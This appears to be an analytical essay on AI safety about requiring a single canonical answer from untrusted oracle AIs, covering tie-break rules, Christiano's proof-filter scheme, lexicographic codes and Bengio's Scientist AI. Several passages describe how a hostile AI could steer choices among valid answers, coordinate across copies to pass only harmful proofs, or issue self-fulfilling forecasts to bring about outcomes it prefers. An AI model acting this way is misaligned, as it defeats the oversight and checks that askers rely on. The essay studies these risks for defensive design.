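# The cost of demanding a single canonical answer to open-ended design and planning questions

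## Why one would demand a single answer, and what it can cost

In writing on AI safety, an *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. Oracles appeal to people because even those who cannot tell what an AI system is aiming at can still confine it, by denying it machinery, money and a network connection and leaving it one channel for its replies. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, calls oracles "strictly safer than general AIs" and also gives a political argument for them. Groups that would never agree on which values to build into a free-acting AI could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays confined and answers accurately.

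Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that even a perfectly boxed AI affects the world through what it tells people. One crude fix they describe is to switch the oracle off before anyone reads its reply. The oracle then gains nothing by manipulating its readers, but it gains nothing by helping them either, and Armstrong and O'Rourke call the result "totally useless". Anyone who wants useful answers from a system they do not trust needs some way to check them.

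The usual check compares an answer with written conditions, called the *specification*, which the *specification writer* sets. A *valid answer* meets every condition. The *answerer* is whoever produces the answer, here mostly an AI system that nobody has good grounds to trust. The question "what is the 100th prime?" has only one valid answer, 541. Once a program has confirmed that answer, the answerer's motives hardly matter, because even a hostile answerer can only say 541 or fail the check.

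An *open-ended question* has many valid answers that differ in ways the asker cares about but has not written down. "Design a bridge for this site" is an example. The specification might list the span, the traffic load, the wind the bridge must withstand and a maximum cost, and an engineering program could test a design against each. Thousands of designs might pass but still differ in how they age, how easily they could be widened later, which firm is the only supplier of their spare parts, and how they look from the river. The asker cares about these differences, but the specification doesn't cover them. "Give me a prime with a hundred digits" also has an enormous number of valid answers, but it isn't open-ended for a teacher who wants one for a classroom exercise and doesn't care which.

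Checking an answer to an open-ended question can show that it is valid, but not why the answerer picked it. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) warns of an oracle whose answers are hard to verify and serve plans unknown to the user. An answer could serve such plans even if it were easy to verify. For example, a bridge design can pass every test and still be the one in thousands that leaves the city dependent on a single supplier. In a comment on Paul Christiano's LessWrong post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), jimrandomh wrote that a proof checker already rules out false answers, and that the remaining danger is a true answer in which everything else that could vary has been "optimized against you".

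### Whether AI systems use the room they have

There is decent evidence that AI systems choose among valid answers in systematic ways, but it does not show that any of them has a hidden purpose.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, asked seven language models to write code for thirty kinds of task that require an outside service. Each kind of task had at least five suitable services from different providers, but the models kept choosing the same few. In speech recognition, 98.6% of the answers from one model, DeepSeek-V2.5, used Google's service, and across all seven models the share was over 78%. Those models are old by now, but Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, found a similar bias in 12 models that search and choose on a user's behalf. Among items that met the same requirements, every model favoured some sources and avoided others.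 An item that met one requirement fewer still won about two-thirds of the time when it came from a preferred source and the better item came from a disfavoured one. A strict check against the requirements would catch the choice of a worse item, but not a bias among items that meet them equally well. Asking another model for a second opinion might not help much either, because the models largely agreed on which sources to prefer.

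A habit a model picked up in training could produce all of this without any aim behind it. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) comes closer to the worrying case, in which the model has a motive, because the researchers supplied one. They gave AI agents a dataset and a question, such as whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state, and told every agent to analyse it rigorously. The instructions differed only in a short paragraph stating a belief about the answer. Each agent fitted a hundred statistical models over ten rounds and then reported one. On all four questions they tried, agents with opposing beliefs reported systematically different results, often with opposite conclusions.

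Most of these reports looked sound. Another AI system, reviewing them for major errors, passed 137 of 160. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training checked a sample of 40, with three reviewers per report, and a majority passed 31. The human figure is rough because the reviewers agreed only weakly with one another. The AI reviewer passed reports on both sides at about the same rate, so discarding the reports it failed would not have removed the slant. The gap also stayed similar when the researchers fixed in advance the quantity that every agent had to estimate.

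### Fixing the answer in advance

If the answerer's freedom to choose is a problem, one remedy is to remove that freedom with a tie-break. A *tie-break* is a rule that selects among answers the specification treats as equally good. The *canonical answer* is the one valid answer selected by a tie-break that was fixed before the answerer replied. Otherwise, any valid answer could be called canonical, since someone could invent a rule afterwards to select it.

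Computer science has an exact version of the idea. In *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden (2017) define a search problem as a set R of pairs (x, y), where y is a valid output for the input x and one x may have many valid y. They assign each x that has a solution a single canonical solution s(x), with (x, s(x)) in R. An untrusted "prover" with unlimited computing power then tries to convince a "verifier" with limited computing power to accept a solution. An honest prover must be able to get s(x) accepted, and no dishonest prover may get anything else accepted, except with small probability. A dishonest prover can still make the exchange fail.

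Besides its effect on the answer, this protection can take a lot of computation to check. Given a logical formula and an assignment of true and false to its variables, a computer can quickly confirm that the assignment makes the formula true. But there is no known fast way to confirm that it is also the first such assignment in dictionary order, which is the obvious candidate for a canonical one. A cleverer rule probably would not help. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if a prover could demonstrate canonical solutions to any NP-complete problem, including this one, in a fixed number of rounds, a standard conjecture of complexity theory would be false. They do give a workable protocol for some other problems, such as matching up the points of two networks that have the same structure.

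At least two designs for safe oracles depend on demanding a single answer. Christiano proposed, and later disowned, a scheme that accepts only the shortest, alphabetically first answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that may give only one valid probability for each query.

The *usefulness cost* of the demand is the value of the best valid answer minus the value of the canonical one, judged by what the asker wants. With V for the set of valid answers, u(y) for the value of answer y to the asker, and c for the canonical answer:

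usefulness cost = max { u(y) : y in V } − u(c)

The cost is never negative, and for the 100th prime it is zero, because V has one member. For the bridge, the cost comes from preferences that u includes but the asker did not write down, so it is hard even to estimate. If the asker could have written them all down, the specification could have included them, and a program could in principle have ranked the designs and picked the best.

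The formula compares the canonical answer with the best one available, which an untrusted answerer might never have given. So a large loss of usefulness is not an argument against the rule until one has some idea whether the answerer would have given that best answer.

### A thousand designs

Suppose a thousand designs pass every check, and their usefulness is spread evenly and independently between 0 and 100. A loyal answerer who knows what the asker wants picks the best design. The best of n such designs is worth 100n/(n + 1) on average, or about 99.9 for a thousand. A hostile answerer with the same knowledge picks the worst, which is worth 100/(n + 1) on average, or about 0.1. A design chosen by a rule unrelated to usefulness, such as alphabetical order of file names, is worth about 50 on average. Compared with a loyal answerer's free choice, the rule therefore lowers expected usefulness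 by about 49.9.

The asker does not know which answerer is on the other end. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes building this predicament as a game, in which a chess player gets advice from an oracle that wants the player either to win or to lose. The player knows the probability of each but not which oracle is talking. If p is the probability of hostility, the answerer in the bridge example delivers on average

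99.9(1 − p) + 0.1p = 99.9 − 99.8p

and this equals 50 when p is one half. The rule beats an answerer of unknown loyalty only if the chance of hostility exceeds one half.

The number of designs does not affect that threshold, because the best and the worst lie equally far from the middle. But the expected loss from the rule grows with the number of valid designs, from about 17 points with two to 41 with ten and close to its ceiling of 50 with a thousand.

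A break-even chance of hostility of one half is surprisingly high. An asker who puts the chance at one in ten would expect about 90 from the answerer and 50 from the rule. But the example assumes a bounded scale, no catastrophic designs, and a rule uncorrelated with quality. The break-even point changes greatly if any of these assumptions fails.

| Case | Loyal answerer | Hostile answerer | Rule | Chance of hostility above which the rule wins |
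|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 99.9 | 0.1 | 50 | 50% |
| No upper limit on usefulness | 374 | 0.05 | 50 | 87% |
| One design in the thousand worth −10,000 | 99.9 | −10,000 | 40 | 0.6% |
| Rule that tends to pick good designs | 99.9 | 0.1 | 80 | 20% |

In the second row, the average is still 50, but the distribution is exponential, so a few designs are far better than the rest. A blind rule almost always misses those few, so we lose much more by giving up an answerer who may be loyal.

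The third row adds one disaster, perhaps a bridge that breaks apart in a wind the tests did not cover. The hostile answerer always finds it, while the rule selects it one time in a thousand, which lowers the rule's average to about 40. A 0.6% chance that the answerer is hostile is then enough to favour the rule. This case is probably closer to what people who worry about superintelligent oracles have in mind. The rule is not safe in itself, however. If the disaster is worth −100,000, the rule's average falls to about −50, and an asker who values having no bridge at zero should not use it.

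In the last row, the rule has some connection with quality. Each point it gains on average lowers the break-even point by about one percentage point.

Calling the answerer "hostile" also assumes that it wants exactly the opposite of what the asker wants, which is a special case. An answerer whose purpose is unrelated to the asker's, such as placing one company's products, would deliver about 50 on average, the same as the rule, so the asker loses no usefulness by letting it choose. The rule still has a benefit in that case, because it stops the answerer from steering a thousand cities towards the same supplier. The usefulness cost leaves out that benefit because it measures only the value of one answer to one asker.

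### Two questions for every case

The tie-break rule need not be arbitrary. Alphabetical order is easy to state but has no bearing on bridges. "Lowest lifetime cost" is more relevant and ought to beat 50, but somebody has to specify how to measure it, and designs that tie on it need another tie-break. The specification writer can also try to narrow the answers to one by adding conditions, such as a steel arch, then a particular grade of steel, then a particular bolt spacing. Conditions that the purpose does not require and that reject useful answers are *over-specification*, and they lose the asker useful designs, as a tie-break does.

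When the answerer no longer makes the choice, whoever wrote the rule has decided which of the thousand designs gets built, whether or not they could foresee the result. For example, Miao and colleagues had agents analyze immigration data, and the 4,392 analyses that passed review gave estimates on both sides of zero. With the other choices held equal, measuring the stock of immigrants cut the odds of a positive result to about a ninth, while measuring the flow multiplied them by about five. A specification writer who required one of these measures in advance, even for a good reason, would have changed the likely finding before any analyst opened the data.

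## Accepting only the shortest, alphabetically first answer

A choice between two ways of measuring immigration plainly affects the finding, but a rule that accepts the shortest answer, and the alphabetically first among equally short ones, seems too mechanical to favour anyone. Christiano relied on this apparent neutrality in his 2010 proposal. He imagined an AI far cleverer than any human that wants to destroy civilisation and can communicate only through a filter, a program its owner controls. The owner can destroy the AI or release it to a place from which it cannot affect our world. This choice is the owner's only leverage, because the AI cares more about its release than about anything else.

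The scheme suits questions whose answers a program can check, such as a request to prove a theorem. Since even a correct proof can contain a threat or a trick, the filter checks the proof, withholds it, and reports only yes or no. It reports after a fixed interval, ten minutes in Christiano's example, so the AI cannot signal anything by replying early or late.

The owner can assemble a whole proof from such reports:

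1. Ask the AI for a proof one binary digit long. Release the AI if the filter reports yes, destroy it if the filter reports no, and create a fresh AI for the next question.
2. Ask for a proof of two digits, then three, and so on until the filter reports yes.
3. Ask for a proof of that length that begins with 0. If the report is no, the proof must begin with 1.
4. Extend the known beginning by one digit at a time until it is a complete proof.

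Suppose the valid solutions are 0110, 1001, 1011 and some longer strings. The first four questions test lengths one to four, and only length four gets a yes. The next four questions find the digits. At least one solution begins with 0, so the first digit is 0. None begins with 00, so the second is 1. None begins with 010, so the third is 1. The last question confirms that 0110 is a solution, so the fourth digit is 0. At two questions per digit, which matches Christiano's figure, eight questions have determined the answer without anyone reading anything the AI wrote.

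The AI cannot obtain a false yes, because the filter reports yes only when it has a valid proof. The AI can lie only by withholding a proof, and doing so forfeits its release. Christiano concluded that the AI had "exactly zero influence" over which solution emerged, though in a sense he found hard to make precise. This is partly because the procedure delivers the shortest proof the AI can find, and a shorter one may exist. Nobody knows a fast way to rule that out, just as nobody knows a fast way to confirm that a satisfying assignment is the first in dictionary order. The canonical answer therefore depends on the AI's ability as well as on the rule, and a weaker AI might lead the owner to a different proof.

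The procedure is also slow. A proof of ten million digits, the length Christiano used as an illustration, takes about twenty million questions. Asked one after another at ten minutes each, they would take about 380 years. He described a faster version that needs about 80 questions for a proof a trillion digits long. The first 40 or so find the proof's length by binary search, each halving the range of possible lengths. The owner then adds random conditions, each of which about half of all candidate proofs meet by chance, and uses another 40 or so questions to find how many conditions leave a single proof. The last AI sends that proof in full because no other message would get through. But this version yields a random valid proof, not the alphabetically first one, as Christiano explained in the comments.

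He warned that in both versions, if a typical solution to the problem is harmful, the owner gets a harmful solution even though the AI had no influence over which one was chosen. His example was a world in which almost all cancer cures also wipe out humanity.

Christiano later added a note saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all". The separate AIs could coordinate without communicating if each withheld every proof except, for example, the first one containing a harmful message. He also had no proof that the threat of destruction would deter them.

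### Two databases

Even if someone fixed the incentives so that the procedure did produce the shortest, alphabetically first valid answer, it would be an odd way to settle a design question.

Suppose two plans for storing a research project's data are identical except for the database they name, Alder or Birch. Both databases meet every condition in the specification, which does not mention default settings. By default, Birch refuses all connections until somebody sets a password, while Alder accepts anyone who finds it on the network. The plans are equally long, so alphabetical order selects the Alder plan, which a hostile AI would also have chosen if it wanted the data exposed.

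If Alder were named Cedar, Birch would win alphabetically. Naming it Fir would let it beat Birch, because a shorter name makes a shorter plan. Renaming a database doesn't change how it works, but a supplier who knew the rule could choose a name to suit it. Writing the plans in another language or file format could also reverse the result.

By the invariance theorem, the lengths of an object's shortest descriptions in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a fixed number of digits, whatever the object. This makes "shortest description" meaningful in the theory of very long strings. But that fixed number can easily be in the thousands, so the theorem doesn't help with two plans that differ by a few characters.

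The random version of the procedure doesn't depend on alphabetical order, but it depends on the encoding in another way. Suppose the plan for Alder includes a setting that has ten permitted values and no practical effect, while the plan for Birch has no such setting. There are then ten valid plans with Alder and one with Birch. If all eleven are equally long, a random draw has a ten in eleven chance of picking Alder.

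For one person who knows nothing about the names, choosing alphabetically is no worse on average than choosing at random. When many people use the same rule, though, they may all end up with the same supplier if the designs include suppliers' names. A weakness in the alphabetically first supplier, such as Alder, would then expose all of them. Independent random choices would spread them across suppliers.

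### What shortness rewards

Length is a less arbitrary criterion than alphabetical order because a short answer has less room for hidden content and leaves the reader less to check. People in computing have searched for the shortest answers to problems, and their results give some idea of what a shortest design would be like.

*Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) describes a program that takes a piece of machine code, the elementary instructions a processor executes, and looks for the shortest code that computes the same function. It tries every combination of a chosen set of instructions, starting at length one and increasing the length until a candidate matches. This is Christiano's search by length, done by brute force and without an AI.

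Massalin's main example is the function that returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. A standard compiler produced nine instructions for it, while the superoptimizer found a version with four. Massalin estimated that most programmers would need eight instructions and clever ones would need six.

The usual program tests whether the number is above zero, then whether it is below zero, and jumps to the right result. The four-instruction version has no jumps. It first doubles the number, which moves the sign into the carry bit, where the processor records overflow from an addition. It uses that bit to produce −1 if the number was negative and 0 otherwise. It then sets the carry bit to 1 if the number was not zero and to 0 otherwise. The last instruction doubles the −1 or 0 and adds the carry bit, which gives −2 + 1 = −1 for a negative number, 0 + 1 = 1 for a positive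 number, and 0 + 0 = 0 for zero.

This is ingenious, but Massalin described the logic as "really convoluted". Someone who later wanted the function to return 2 for numbers above a hundred could add a line to the usual program, but would probably have to rewrite the short one from scratch. Massalin found the tool most useful when programmers applied it to small sections of code and kept the program's overall flow readable, so that people could still maintain it.

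The shortest program also depends on the machine. The same function takes four instructions on Motorola's 68000 processor and three on Intel's 8086, which has an instruction that fills a second register with copies of a number's sign bit.

The shortest program is also not always the fastest. The classical way to find a number's absolute value takes three instructions, which test the number, jump ahead if it is positive, and otherwise negate it. Massalin removed jumps from the permitted set, and the superoptimizer then found a five-instruction version that might run faster on processors that handle jumps slowly. A rule that accepted only the shortest answer would never have produced this version. The superoptimizer found it because Massalin knew that jumps can be slow and excluded them.

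It is also hard to check that a candidate is correct. Massalin's first version proved that each candidate was equivalent to the original, and could test about 40 programs a second. A later version ran each candidate on a few well-chosen inputs and tested 50,000 a second. Another article called *Superoptimizer* (Cox, 2008) points out that a sequence that passes such tests may not match the function exactly, though it usually does and a person can check it. Massalin inspected the results by hand and had not found a wrong one, but those programs had about a dozen instructions at most. A person could not inspect the design of a bridge or a hospital's computer system so completely.

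A search for the shortest design that passes the tests would therefore tend to leave out anything the tests don't measure. For a bridge, this might include walkways for inspectors or notes for the engineers who will later have to widen it. For the databases, an extra line in the plan could make Alder require a password. The rule would exclude that line because the specification doesn't require it and the plan is shorter without it, even though the asker would surely want it.

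Requiring the shortest answer does less harm when nobody needs to understand or change it. Granlund and Kenner (1992), in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler*, applied Massalin's method to a widely used compiler. Programmers rarely edit a compiler's output, because they edit the source code and compile it again. They mostly want the output to be correct, small and fast, so a shortest-program rule can't do them much harm.

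### Where alphabetical order works well

Alphabetical order has one impressive success, in the theory of error-correcting codes. Such a code is a list of words, for example strings of zeros and ones, in which any two differ in at least *d* places. If noise changes fewer than *d*/2 digits of a transmitted word, the receiver can still tell which word the sender meant. For a given word length and *d*, designers usually want as many codewords as possible.

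*Lexicographic Codes* (Conway and Sloane, 1986) studies a simple way of building these lists. The method starts with the all-zero word, goes through the other words in dictionary order, and accepts each one that differs in at least *d* places from every word accepted so far. With three binary digits and *d* = 2, it accepts 000, 011, 101 and 110, and rejects the other four words. No binary code with that length and minimum distance has more codewords.

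The rule also does well on difficult problems. With 24 digits and *d* = 8, it produces the 4,096 words of the binary Golay code, which can correct any three wrong digits. The *Handbook of Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) lists the Golay code, the Hamming codes and several others as lexicographic codes. Conway and Sloane found that binary lexicographic codes with lengths up to 44 and distances up to 10 were often as large as the best codes known at the time. The rest fell short by one or two dimensions, so they had a half or a quarter as many words.

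One reason is that all the words start out equal. Whichever word the rule accepts, it rules out the same number of others, namely those that differ from it in fewer than *d* places. The rule stops only when the accepted words have between them ruled out everything else. So the number of codewords is at least

number of words of the given length ÷ number of words within *d* − 1 places of any one word

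and this holds for any order, alphabetical or not. For 24 digits and *d* = 8, it comes to 16,777,216 ÷ 536,155, or a little over 31, so every order yields at least 32 codewords.

This lower bound is valid but far below 4,096, and algebra explains the difference. When the alphabet has two symbols, the codes built by this rule are linear, meaning that adding two codewords digit by digit, without carrying, gives another codeword. A few accepted words then generate all the others in a regular pattern. Brualdi and Pless (1993) proved in *Greedy Codes* that linearity holds for a whole family of orders, including the alphabetical one. Fon-Der-Flaass (1996) showed in *A Note on Greedy Codes* that these codes also meet a standard lower bound on size. The choice of order within that family can still affect a code's quality, and Brualdi and Pless found orders that gave better codes than the alphabetical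 one.

The protection largely disappears when the words use three symbols instead of two. For words of length 12 that differ in at least six places, Conway and Sloane's alphabetical rule gives 124 codewords, while the ternary Golay code, with the same length and distance, has 729. Irie (2026), in *On linear lexicographic codes*, obtained the Golay code from the same rule by slightly changing the order. Such an order comes from a list of basic words, and Irie changed one of the first nine by adding a 1 in the tenth position. Adding the 1 in a later position did not produce the Golay code.

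Even with two symbols, an extra condition can spoil the result. Conway and Sloane also applied the rule to words of length 24 that contain a fixed number of ones. With eight ones and *d* = 8, it produced 759 words, which is the maximum possible and the number of words with eight ones in the Golay code. With twelve ones, it produced 481, at least 2,095 short of the maximum, since the Golay code contains 2,576 such words. The order was equally arbitrary in both cases, and the user could not have predicted from it which result to expect.

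### Whether design questions have the same structure

For some problems, mathematicians can tell in advance that the order won't make the result worse. The relevant structure is a *matroid*, a collection of permitted sets in which, among other things, every set that cannot take another member has the same size. One common method repeatedly adds the most valuable item that still fits. Vince gives the standard result that this method finds the highest total for every assignment of positive values if and only if the structure is a matroid.

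Codes are not matroids, so the order in which codewords are accepted can change how many fit. With three binary digits and *d* = 2, someone who accepts 000 and then 111 can add no more codewords and ends with two, whereas alphabetical order gave four.

Some cable network problems do have matroid structure. Suppose five towns, A to E, need a network with no redundant links, and a cable between any two towns costs the same. Every such network has four cables, so the total cost is the same whatever order the planner considers them in. Choosing cables alphabetically gives AB, AC, AD and AE, which makes town A the hub, and a flood there would cut the other four towns off from one another. The chain AB, BC, CD, DE costs just as much, but a flood at A would leave the other four connected. Giving the name A to a different town would make that town the hub. The matroid structure guarantees the cost,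 which the planner specified, but not how well the network survives a flood.

I think the main difference between codes and most designs is that someone who wants a code of a given length can usually state the whole aim as a number of words and a minimum distance. Rearranging the positions in every word gives an equally good code, whereas exchanging Alder for Birch changes who can read the data. Users of codes can also tell when the rule has produced a poor one. Conway and Sloane compared their results with published tables of the best codes known, and anyone who gets 481 words where a table lists 2,576 can reject the result. Someone given a single canonical bridge design has no such table to check it against.

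Some parts of a design are nevertheless as interchangeable as positions in a codeword. It rarely matters which of two hundred identical bolts is number one, or in what order a program lists the files it needs. A project could require all its code in a canonical form that settles such details. The asker would lose very little, and an untrusted answerer could no longer use those details to hide a message. However, a rule that seems to affect only form can also affect substance. Limiting a program to three of the processor's registers, the small stores that hold numbers in current use, may look like a matter of form but can make the program slower. Canonical form would also leave some substantive choices open, such as whether a program connects to Alder or Birch.

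## An AI that may only return one correct probability

Instead of a plan, the team choosing between Alder and Birch could ask for the probability that a stranger will read its data within a year if it stores the data in Alder with the default settings. Given fixed evidence and starting assumptions, this question has only one correct answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, whose lead author is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes an oracle that answers only questions of this kind.

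Scientist AI is a research plan for an oracle that would answer queries with probabilities. Each query would consist of a description of some conditions, X, and a statement that is either true or false, Y, and the oracle would return the probability of Y given X. Its world model would produce theories that could explain the data, and its inference machine would use those theories to work out the probability.

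### Why only one answer is correct

The design follows Bayes' rule, which gives every theory T a weight:

weight of T ∝ 2^(−length of T in bits) × P(data | T)

The first factor, the *prior*, halves the weight for each extra bit it takes to state the theory. The second factor favours theories that made the observed data likely. The weights, scaled to add up to 1, then determine an average of the theories' predictions:

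P(Y | X, data) = sum over all T of weight(T) × P(Y | X, T)

This form assumes that X itself is not evidence for or against any theory.

Suppose an engineer asks whether a bridge's bearings will seize within 30 years, and there are only two theories. Theory A is that road salt damages this type of bearing, and theory B is that it does not. A takes three more bits to state, so it starts with an eighth of B's weight. But the data had a 40% chance of occurring under A and a 5% chance under B, which raises A's weight eightfold relative to B's and makes the two equal. If the probability of seizure is 90% under A and 10% under B, the only correct answer is 50%.

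Bengio's team wants each question to have only one correct probability because "multiple equally correct answers could let hidden agentic processes manipulate outcomes". An AI that has to return 50% cannot adjust its answer to favour one maker of bearings. Christiano's procedure needed a tie-break to choose among valid answers, but no tie-break is needed here because the question has only one.

However, a question has only one correct probability for a given prior, and the prior, like the choice of the shortest plan, depends on the language. In a language with a short word for salt damage, A might take no more bits than B. After the data, A would then have eight-ninths of the weight, and the correct answer would be 81%. A second, equally strong set of data would bring the answers closer, to 81% in the first language and 89% in this one, and with enough data the choice of language would hardly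 matter. But there may be little data on a new type of bridge, and the proposal leaves open how to choose the language.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the design further and requires a program that separates facts from claims. If a brochure promises that some bearings last a century, the AI learns that the supplier made the promise, not that it is true. The paper specifies what this program must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. Its analysis also excludes the possibility that someone engineers the prior or the data so that the correct answers lead to harm.

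### When several answers would be correct

A conditional probability is a fraction:

P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X)

If X is impossible, the fraction is 0/0 and no answer is more correct than another. An engineer could cause this by accidentally writing a contradictory brief, such as one for a bridge with a pier in midstream and no supports in the river. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a *guardrail*, another copy of Scientist AI that checks queries and answers and can reject them. It can also reject very unlikely conditions, because small numerical errors can greatly change the result when the denominator is tiny.

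This protection can make the AI less useful. Suppose a design brief has ten independent conditions, and a new bridge has a one in ten chance of meeting each. Only one new bridge in ten billion would meet all ten. A guardrail that rejected anything less likely than one in a billion would block questions about such a bridge, even though the person asking may want an unusual one.

More than one probability can also be correct when a forecast affects the outcome it predicts. If an AI announces a 90% chance that a supplier will go bankrupt, customers may leave and make bankruptcy 90% likely. If it announces 10%, they may stay, and the chance may be 10%. Both forecasts would be correct, so an AI that preferred one outcome could pick the forecast that made it more likely.

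One way to get a single answer is to ask for the chance of bankruptcy if nobody were to read the forecast. But real customers will read it, so the answer may be wrong by the time it matters.

Bengio and colleagues instead have the AI estimate, for each possible announcement q, how likely bankruptcy would be if somebody announced q. They look for a forecast that stays correct after its release:

q = P(bankruptcy | somebody announces q)

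There may be several such values of q, or none. If there are several, separate code called the *scaffold* must choose among them using explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm. Whoever writes these criteria may be deciding whether a company survives. If no value fits exactly, the scaffold can release one that comes close.

They also require that training never reward a predictor for bringing about a preferred future. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of moving up equals whatever probability the AI announces, as long as that lies between 25% and 75%. Every probability in this range is correct once announced, so an AI could use its forecasts to steer the number. But a predictor that treats mirror-image futures alike cannot steer it to 5 from both sides, because it would have to steer just as strongly towards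 −5. It could still steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image.

Nobody can average over every possible theory, so Scientist AI would use a neural network to approximate the correct probabilities. More computing power should bring the network closer to them. Until it reaches them, many different networks could have about the same training error and still give different answers.

Bengio and colleagues argue that few of these networks would be dangerous. They consider harms that take large or numerous errors, and prove under certain assumptions that

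P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among predictors with about the same error, and C is the largest factor by which training can raise such a share. In practice, nobody can compute either number directly. The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where serious harm results only after the guardrail misjudges 100 replies to each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, independently of the others, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). Real errors are not independent, and the theorem does not assume independence. However, a predictor might need to make only a single error to favour one supplier's bearings.

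### Scoring designs that somebody else proposes

Anyone who wants a design from Scientist AI has to rephrase the request as questions about probabilities. The simplest way is to have people or another program propose candidate designs, then ask about each one.

Suppose a town wants protection from its river, and somebody proposes three designs: a wall, an upstream basin to hold floodwater, and a set of pumps. For each design, the town asks the AI how likely the town centre is to stay dry until 2060 if the town builds it, and how likely the design is to worsen floods in a village downstream. Estimating the cost takes more queries, because each query must be about a statement that is either true or false. The town can ask for the chance that the cost is at least 1 million, at least 2 million, and so on. These chances add up to the expected cost in millions, to within one million.

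To compare the designs, the town needs a formula such as

score = a × P(town stays dry) − cost − b × P(worse floods downstream)

where a is the value of keeping the town dry and b is the value of sparing the village, both in millions. Assume that the AI answers every query correctly.

| Design | Town stays dry | Cost (millions) | Worse floods downstream | Score with a = 300, b = 20 | Score with a = 300, b = 200 | Score with a = 100, b = 20 |
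|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 95% | 40 | 30% | **239** | 185 | 49 |
| Basin | 90% | 50 | 5% | 219 | **210** | 39 |
| Pumps | 80% | 20 | 10% | 218 | 200 | **58** |

Although each estimate has only one correct value, the choice of design also depends on how the council weights the outcomes, and each design ranks first under one pair of weights. The AI can tell the town how likely the wall is to flood the village, but it can't say how much the town should care about that. If the council sets a at 300 and b at 20, the wall ranks first and the village bears the risk of flooding.

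A limit on harm can change the result even if the weights stay the same. If the town rejects every design with more than a 20% chance of worse floods downstream, that rules out the wall, and the first pair of weights selects the basin over the pumps by one point. With a limit of 8%, only the basin is left, so the weights no longer matter.

Whoever proposes the candidates may have even more influence. Suppose that restoring a marsh upstream would give the town a 90% chance of staying dry, cost 25 million, and carry a 3% risk for the village. The marsh would score about 244, 239 and 64 under the three pairs of weights, beating the winner each time. But the AI gives no probabilities for a design that nobody asks about. If the weights express what the town wants, leaving out the marsh makes the chosen design worth about 5, 29 or 6 million less to the town than the marsh would have been. An untrusted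 AI that proposed the candidates could also offer three designs that all need one company's floodgates, and accurate scoring would not remove that company's advantage.

The example also shows that a small error can change the design. Under the second pair of weights, the basin beats the pumps by 10 points. If the AI overestimated the pumps' chance of keeping the town dry by four percentage points, the pumps would score 212 and win. This is a single error, so it could occur even if 10,000 coordinated errors are unlikely.

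### Asking the AI to propose something

Nobody can list every possible bridge or experiment, so an AI could draw candidates at random, with better ones more likely to come up. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes this for scientific experiments, where a good experiment is one whose result should greatly reduce uncertainty about which theory is true.

In the bearings example, A and B ended up equally likely. A salt-spray test that always makes the bearing seize under A and never does under B would settle the question, which is worth one bit of information. A test with the same expected results under both theories is worth nothing. To train a generator that favours informative experiments, the researchers would repeat these steps:

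1. Draw a candidate experiment from the current generator.
2. Draw a relevant theory, with more probable theories coming up more often.
3. Draw a result that the experiment might have if the theory were true.
4. Compare the probability of that result under the theory with its average probability over all theories, and train a second network to estimate the information gain from such comparisons.

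The generator then learns from these estimates, a guardrail screens out dangerous or unethical experiments, and people carry out or simulate the rest.

This method works best when the asker actually wants information. Even then, one bit of information about the bearings counts as much as one bit about the paint, unless someone restricts the theories to those that matter. The method also needs another rule to account for the cost of an experiment.

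If the town chose a flood scheme at random, somebody would have to decide how strongly to favour high scores. If the chances were proportional to the scores under the first pair of weights, the wall would be chosen 35% of the time and the other two designs about 32% each. If every ten extra points multiplied a design's chance by about 2.7, the wall would be chosen 80% of the time. Nobody could tell from a single draw whether it had been rigged. If the town supplied the random numbers itself, a given network would have to return a particular design, but errors in the network could still favour some designs over others.

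The town could also ask directly for a plan, for example by asking what it had probably built, given that it stayed dry. Bengio's team warns that such requests could bring back the risks of an AI that pursues goals, even though nobody trained it with rewards. One reason is that sampling plans that are likely to succeed may resemble maximising a reward. The flood query, for instance, favours any plan that keeps the town dry, even if it floods the village. The other reason is that the safety rules may make a goal hard to reach, so that a search for plans finds loopholes in the rules. Adding a condition that the village also stays dry would help with the first problem, but it could worsen the second if very few plans can meet both conditions.

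### What the scaffold decides

In the 2026 version, the scaffold handles creative work and anything else that involves pursuing a goal. It can search databases, run simulations and ask an untrusted AI agent for ideas. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio agreed that the design is more compatible with agency than people had appreciated, and said he could have communicated this better. But the mathematical safety argument covers only the predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of scaffolds that act as agents to later work.

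The predictor estimates how much releasing each answer, rather than withholding it, would raise the chance of some harmful event. If the increase reaches a threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer. The designers choose both the event and the threshold, and Bengio and colleagues call the choice of event a very difficult moral question. Dependence on a single supplier would count as a harm only if the designers included it.

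The scaffold measures the increase in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. With a threshold of 0.5, it would block an answer that raised the probability from 0.01% to 0.02%, an increase of 0.69 in log-odds, but release one that raised it from 30% to 40%, an increase of 0.44. This may suit rare catastrophes, where doubling the risk is alarming, but villagers downstream would probably prefer a limit on the increase in percentage points.

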